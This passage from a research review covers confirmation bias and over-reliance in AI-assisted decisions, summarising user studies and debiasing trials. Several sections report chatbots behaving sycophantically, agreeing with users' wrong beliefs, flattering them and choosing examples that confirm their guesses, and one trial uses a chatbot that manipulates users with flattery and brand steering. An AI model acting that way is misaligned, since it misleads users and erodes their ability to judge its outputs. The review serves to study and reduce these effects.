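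Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70 per cent of cases) than when it was consistent (83 per cent). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by population figures that put the share at about half. The contradictions arose by accident, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the gap.

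A link helps only if people open it or treat it as a sign of quality, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which reports the user study in Sun's thesis, put the evidence on the same screen instead. The 208 participants saw an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. They could accept each verdict or decide that it needed more research. They could also click to open two documents for each claim, and 64 per cent of them opened both every time.

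One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. They accepted 58, 52 and 54 per cent of verdicts respectively, with no significant difference. All three groups were much better at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones than the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment, accepting 73 per cent of correct verdicts and 36 per cent of incorrect ones on average. But participants partly used the explanations in place of the evidence, as those without one were more likely to open all the documents (83 per cent, against 55 and 57 per cent in the other groups).

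Warren and colleagues asked people afterwards how familiar the claims were, and found that familiarity made no difference. They did not ask whether people had believed the claims, so they could not tell whether someone who has long disliked wind farms reads the evidence on windmills differently from someone who has never thought about them.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

Researchers prepared all the explanations in these four experiments in advance, so the AI could not adapt them to what a participant thought. Chatbots can adapt their explanations, because people often reveal their opinion when they ask a question. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively.

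In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) cite tests in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with users' incorrect beliefs 64 per cent of the time on average. They suggest several causes, including training on human ratings, which tend to be higher for agreeable responses.

The loan officer's prediction system gives the same output whatever she believes about job changes, so its agreement with her can be some evidence that she is right. But if she tells a sycophantic chatbot that people who change jobs often are bad risks, it may give her three reasons supporting that view, and it may do the same for a colleague who tells it the opposite. Its agreement is therefore no evidence for either view, just as the estate agent could learn nothing from a system that only reproduced her own opinions.

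Batista and Griffiths work this out for Wason's number puzzle. Suppose a user has seen 2, 4, 6 and thinks two rules equally likely: "even numbers going up by two" and "any three even numbers". She tells the chatbot that she favours the first rule, and it gives her 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 as further examples. She assumes that it picked them at random from all the triplets that fit the true rule, which would make each one, say, ten times as likely under the first rule as under the second. By Bayes' rule:

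odds she calculates = 1 × 10 × 10 = 100 to 1

But the chatbot chose triplets to fit her guess. They satisfy both rules, so it would have offered them whichever rule was true, and each likelihood ratio is one:

correct odds = 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 to 1

She is now 99 per cent sure of a rule that she should still give a 50 per cent chance. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that if users state hypotheses in proportion to how likely they find them, examples chosen this way leave the average belief across users unchanged, so the group gets no closer to the truth. Each user, however, becomes surer of the hypothesis she stated. The users in this model have no confirmation bias. They apply Bayes' rule correctly but are wrong about how the chatbot chose its examples.

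The researchers then ran the puzzle with 557 people and the model GPT-5.1. The true rule was "any three even numbers". In each of three rounds, participants saw a triplet, stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose triplets | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
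| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about triplets | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no instructions about triplets, the model had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Its effect on confidence differed from that of random triplets by 1.92 standard deviations, a very large difference. Most of this difference arose because confidence fell sharply among people who saw random triplets, while the uninstructed model raised it only slightly. The model did harm mainly by not showing people examples that would have proved them wrong. Dropouts make the comparison less exact, since 16 per cent of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose guesses the model was told to confirm.

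### Effects on attitudes and certainty

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots in three experiments. The researchers measured participants' attitudes and certainty before and after the chat, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased.

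One-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation made them enjoy the chat. A chatbot could therefore strengthen a belief without flattery, by choosing which facts to mention. However, these results apply to chatbots that researchers had instructed to be sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the standard models in the same experiments had no effect on attitudes.

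In a study of personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which most people thought they were in the wrong, and read a response that either supported or criticised them. In another, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In the 2025 preprint, the effect of sycophancy on how far people felt they were in the right was 2.07 for the imagined disputes (95 per cent confidence interval 1.75 to 2.39) and 1.03 for the real ones (0.81 to 1.26). The effect may have been smaller for real conflicts because people had already made up their minds about them.

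These figures compare a sycophantic AI with one that did not take the user's side, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of agreement from that of criticism by comparing an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one and, in some of its studies, a challenging one. Adding a group that uses no chatbot would also show whether using AI makes people surer of themselves.

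### When chatbots move people away from their views

Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group and found that ordinary chatbots moved people away from their initial leanings. The 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest in stocks or give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once or first talked for up to four minutes with a chatbot, in a conversation whose opening message stated their leaning.

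The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, people who leaned towards a high number ended up 0.11 standard deviations lower than they would have without the chat, and those who leaned towards a low number ended up 0.10 higher. The chat narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom predicted that the gap would grow, but the survey had drawn their attention to sycophancy beforehand.

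A second chatbot, told to help people feel confident in their leaning, raised supporting considerations 77 per cent of the time. With this chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chat. Sycophancy therefore affected decisions, but at this level it only cancelled out the effect of the useful information in the conversation. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

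Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a chatbot to favour their side and take this into account. The user in the number puzzle goes wrong because she doesn't know that the chatbot chooses triplets to suit her. If she knew, she would learn only from triplets that did not fit her guess, but she would learn a good deal from those. Similarly, an objection from a chatbot that usually agrees can be strong evidence. Even a wary user can learn nothing from a chatbot that only confirms, but 38 per cent of the ordinary chatbot's considerations went against the participant's leaning.

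The result may not carry over to beliefs that matter more to people. People who have just read about an investment task lean one way but are rarely convinced, and the property experts in Bauer and colleagues' study discounted explanations mainly when they were sure of their beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including the main ones available in September 2026. All of them raised more supporting than opposing considerations, though about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment.

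Chatbots can also weaken firmly held false beliefs by arguing against them. Costello and colleagues (2024) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average. This chatbot also knew what the user thought, but it used that information to choose relevant counterarguments. Whether a chatbot confirms or challenges a user's stated belief can therefore depend on how developers have trained and instructed the model.

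## Trials of ways to reduce the bias

Researchers have tried many ways of making people think harder about AI outputs, but most of the trials measure over-reliance, and a remedy for over-reliance could make confirmation bias worse. Suppose the loan officer expects an applicant to repay and the system predicts default. If a remedy makes her warier of the system, she will keep her own answer more often, which counts as less over-reliance whenever the system is wrong. But the confident property experts in Bauer and colleagues' study already gave little weight to explanations that contradicted them, and more wariness would have led them to give even less. To find out whether a remedy reduces confirmation bias, researchers have to record what users believed beforehand and compare cases where the AI agreed with cases where it did not.

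### The cost of doubting agreement

Encouraging doubt can also cost correct answers. Suppose the loan officer and the system agree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and 90 of those answers are right. Doubting all of them equally puts nine correct answers at risk for each error she might catch. If she reverses one in ten at random, she gives up nine correct answers and corrects one error:

90 − 9 + 1 = 82 correct answers

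If an AI gets 90 of 100 answers right, a loan officer who overrides it will improve on its accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. Reversing half of the wrong answers and one in twenty of the right ones would be just enough, since she would correct 5 errors and introduce an average of 4.5. People rarely tell wrong answers from right ones that well. At the rates in Warren and colleagues' experiment, where participants could read evidence on every claim, the loan officer would question about 6 of the 10 errors and 24 of the 90 correct answers.

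She can question an answer without reversing it. If she checks the applicant's payslips first, she should keep most of the correct answers, and the main drawback is the time it takes. At five minutes a case, checking all 100 would take more than eight hours and find at most ten errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an error costs, and a bad loan may cost the bank far more than an hour of her time.

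### Before the output appears

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts quick judgement to make people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online participants, who were shown photographs of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, lower-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with explanations, and picked the right ingredient to remove 75 per cent of the time. Depending on the design, participants had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately.

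| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not make people significantly more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Judging from the averages, people's accuracy on the questions it got right must have fallen from about 72 to 67 per cent, which cancelled most of the gain from reduced over-reliance. Participants also found the forcing designs more complicated to use.

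The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that deciding first works better than waiting. People who enjoy demanding thought seemed to benefit more. Their over-reliance fell from 77 to 57 per cent, while among the others it fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The trial measured how often people followed wrong suggestions. The decide-first design recorded an initial judgement, but the comparison does not separate suggestions that agreed with it from those that did not.

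Ha and Kim (2024), in *Improving Trust in AI with Mitigating Confirmation Bias*, set out to measure confirmation bias in people using explainable AI. They assigned each participant to one of twelve combinations of four debiasing conditions and three types of explanation. Giving people information in advance reduced the bias. Written explanations produced more trust than visual ones and especially helped people who decided quickly.

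Information given in advance might reduce the bias by making people judge evidence more fairly, or by changing their prior beliefs so that less of the evidence conflicts with them. If it tells them how accurate the system is, they also have less reason to judge the system by whether it agrees with them, as Lu and Yin's second experiment showed. The higher trust in written explanations is not a benefit in itself, because people may trust fluent text more than it deserves.

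Another option is to warn people about the ways an AI system can mislead them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a trial in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, including flattery and favouring a brand. Some participants read a briefing beforehand, and others received warnings during the conversation when a second AI system detected a tactic. Half of each group also did a writing task meant to make them think harder.

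| Type of warning | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat and a required reply | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning during the chat made a statistically significant difference. For example, 13 per cent of people who received it chose a worse and more expensive hotel, compared with 50 per cent of those who received no warning. Requiring a reply had no detectable additional effect, though with 30 people in each group the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Participants followed the chatbot most often when it was sycophantic (77 per cent of the time) and marked only 4 per cent of its sycophantic messages as manipulative. The trial did not record what participants wanted before the chat, so it measures resistance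 to steering rather than confirmation bias.

### Changing the explanation

An explanation can include evidence against the AI's answer as well as for it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, arguments on both sides seemed to help people reject wrong answers, although the gain could have been due to chance. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment, in which 192 participants each answered four hard questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. To record their initial beliefs, participants first gave a probability for each answer. Half then read a language model's arguments for both answers. Everyone discussed the question with the model before giving a final probability. Participants knew that the model was usually right, and its own answer was correct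 on three of the four questions.

People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. Someone who started out 50 per cent confident in that answer would have ended at about 74 per cent with the arguments and 83 per cent without them. Those who read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Overall, they were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the model alone would have scored 75 per cent. Their stated probabilities were further from the truth on average, although people who defer to a model that is usually right will usually look well calibrated.

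This result does not show that the arguments reduced confirmation bias. Although the researchers had the prior probabilities, they measured movement towards the model's answer without separating participants who already favoured it from those who did not. People may have moved less because they resisted a machine's authority, or because they found reasons in the arguments to keep their first opinion.

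In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 such questions after reading a model's answer and doing about 20 minutes of online research on each. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer. This group was right 73 per cent of the time and the other 74 per cent. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Participants may have looked for support for the answer they had just read, which would be biased search, or the sources they found may have been misleading. Even after up to 16 hours of research each, they were no more accurate than the model, which was right on 75 per cent of the questions.

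Evidence against an answer helps only if people read it. Beretta and Rinzivillo argue that people look for explanations they expect to be useful, pleasant to know or in line with what they already think. An assistant that openly takes the other side may be harder to ignore. In *Biased AI improves human decision-making but reduces trust*, Lai, Kim and colleagues had 2,500 people evaluate information with help from politically slanted or neutral versions of GPT-4o. People judged the information better and with less bias when the assistant was slanted, especially when they encountered opposing views. But they trusted the slanted assistant too little and the neutral one too much, so users might not choose the version that helps them more.

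Counterfactual explanations describe how the AI's answer could have been different, so they may also prompt people to consider alternatives. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, report that in clinical decisions such explanations can reduce over-reliance on wrong outputs but also increase mental effort.

Leaving out part of an explanation, so that users have to work out the rest, has been less successful. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 others to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full ones reduced it more. People can check a full explanation in these tasks by adding up the distances or rereading the sentence. A loan officer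 has no such check, so the result may not apply to loan decisions.

#### Pairing explanations

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing two explanations that correct each other's likely misreadings. For example, a feature-based explanation of a patient's predicted heart attack risk might be a bar chart in which cholesterol has the longest bar, and the patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual explanation might show that the prediction would also change if the patient lowered their blood pressure and exercised more. On its own, the counterfactual could suggest that cholesterol hardly matters, which the bar chart corrects.

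Xuan and colleagues want the second explanation to add as much as possible while sharing enough with the first for users to connect the two. They define what it adds as:

new information = information in the second explanation − overlap with the first

A pair of explanations overlaps too much if both describe how to change the prediction, and has too little in common if one is a counterfactual for one patient and the other ranks features across all patients. No user study has tested the framework, so nobody yet knows whether pairs reduce misreading or just give people more to read. A patient who already blames cholesterol might read only the bar chart. The pair also does not correct the causal misreading, since changing a prediction is different from preventing a heart attack.

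### Pauses, questions and feedback after the output

More time seems to help people reject wrong outputs. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people given 25 seconds to decide disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often than people given 10 seconds. This result, too, concerns over-reliance or anchoring, and the extra time may simply let people return to their own view.

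Questions that reduce the bias are harder to design. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted them most often. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that looking for assumptions is better than no question. In an adjusted analysis, the assumptions group had lower odds of a correct judgement than the group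 without questions, which contradicts the raw averages.

Participants still rated the "what if" question as more helpful, so an organisation that asked its staff to choose between the two would pick the worse one. The questions did not significantly increase mental effort. The researchers recorded how ready participants thought each draft was before and after the question, but not what they believed about the subject, so this trial did not measure confirmation bias either. *Who Does What?* notes that some research has found that forcing can worsen automation bias, and that doctors can tire of alerts.

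Feedback on real outcomes seems better suited to addressing confirmation bias, because it lets people judge the AI by something other than whether it agrees with them. However, Lu and Yin gave their participants a single summary of the model's accuracy, and learning from one outcome at a time is harder. If an AI is right 71 per cent of the time, its accuracy over 30 cases will typically be about 8 percentage points above or below that figure.

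Outcomes can also be missing for the decisions where feedback matters most. When the loan officer and the system agree to turn an applicant down, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid. If both are wrong, feedback can't reveal the mistake unless the bank lends to a few such applicants anyway, which costs money. Feedback from approved loans alone could make the officer and the system look more accurate than they are. Employment agencies, by contrast, learn what happened to everyone who stays in their records.

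### Adapting help to the user's trust

A system could intervene only when a user trusts it too little or too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with lay people answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 cases, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final decision, learned which answer was right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

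Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, up from 40 per cent otherwise. The adaptive system therefore explained why its answer might be right when trust was below 5 and why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. The table shows the results of a version that used a real language model to help 60 lay people:

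| | No intervention | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Showing explanations in every case helped less, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking had no clear benefit when trust was low. Participants who got a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so some of the explanation's effect may have come from the delay rather than the text.

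Srinivasan and Thomason recorded first judgements but left out every case in which the AI agreed with the participant, because people almost always kept those answers. Their trial therefore did not measure false confirmation, but it is relevant to the other half of confirmation bias, which is giving too little weight to disagreement. A supporting explanation made people with low trust more willing to accept correct advice that contradicted them. It is unclear whether they had resisted such advice because of their beliefs about the case or their low opinion of the AI. All groups received feedback after every case, so the trial did not test the effect of feedback, but it shows that people can still trust an AI too much or too little after seeing its mistakes.

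Few people would rate their trust after every decision outside an experiment, so the researchers tried to estimate it from the AI's recent record and similar information. The best estimate correlated with the ratings at only 0.51, and all the methods were poor at detecting very high or low trust. The researchers also warn that companies could use such estimates to manipulate people, and recommend telling users when a system is tracking their trust.

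Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, trained an algorithm to choose what kind of help to give, using data from 142 people who had chosen exercise programmes with various kinds of support, such as a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone or help on request. The algorithm based its choice on the AI's certainty, how much the person seemed to know and how much they enjoyed demanding thought. In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who received help that the algorithm chose to improve accuracy made better decisions than those who received any other kind of support. They also did better than either the AI alone or people working alone, which the forcing designs of 2021 had not achieved.

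One reason to adapt the help is that people who did not enjoy demanding thought seldom asked for help, while people who enjoyed it were more than twice as likely to ask. A design that relies on people asking for an explanation will therefore miss many of them. The algorithm was less successful at helping people learn the task. It was not designed to detect agreement with a user's prior beliefs, although a future version could take that into account.

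### Recommendations without a trial

Researchers often recommend training people to notice the bias. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* cites research on human advisers in which training by observation reduced biases and made people more willing to take advice, and it suggests studying such training for AI advice. For chatbots, *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* proposes having people ask about a treatment's benefits and then its risks, so that they see how their wording affects the answer. It also proposes having them plan to search for the opposite of any important claim they look up. Both steps take little effort, but people may ask the opposite question and still believe only the answer they prefer.

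No trial described here tested having staff openly discuss conflicting explanations. A bank could hold regular meetings about cases in which the chart contradicted what loan officers expected, and discuss whether the model's reasoning or the officers' was better. This might reveal that some officers had never believed job changes matter. But if nearly all of them believe it, the discussion could strengthen the belief and give it the group's backing. A fair trial would record each officer's beliefs privately before the meeting and randomise whole branches, because colleagues influence each other.

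Wan and colleagues' proposal to audit confidence as well as decisions is also untested. The bank could ask officers how sure they are of each decision, then compare loans whose charts matched the officers' beliefs with loans whose charts did not. If officers were surer of the matching cases but those loans defaulted just as often, their extra confidence would be unjustified. Such an audit would detect the problem but not correct it, and officers who knew about it might start reporting the confidence they thought the bank wanted.
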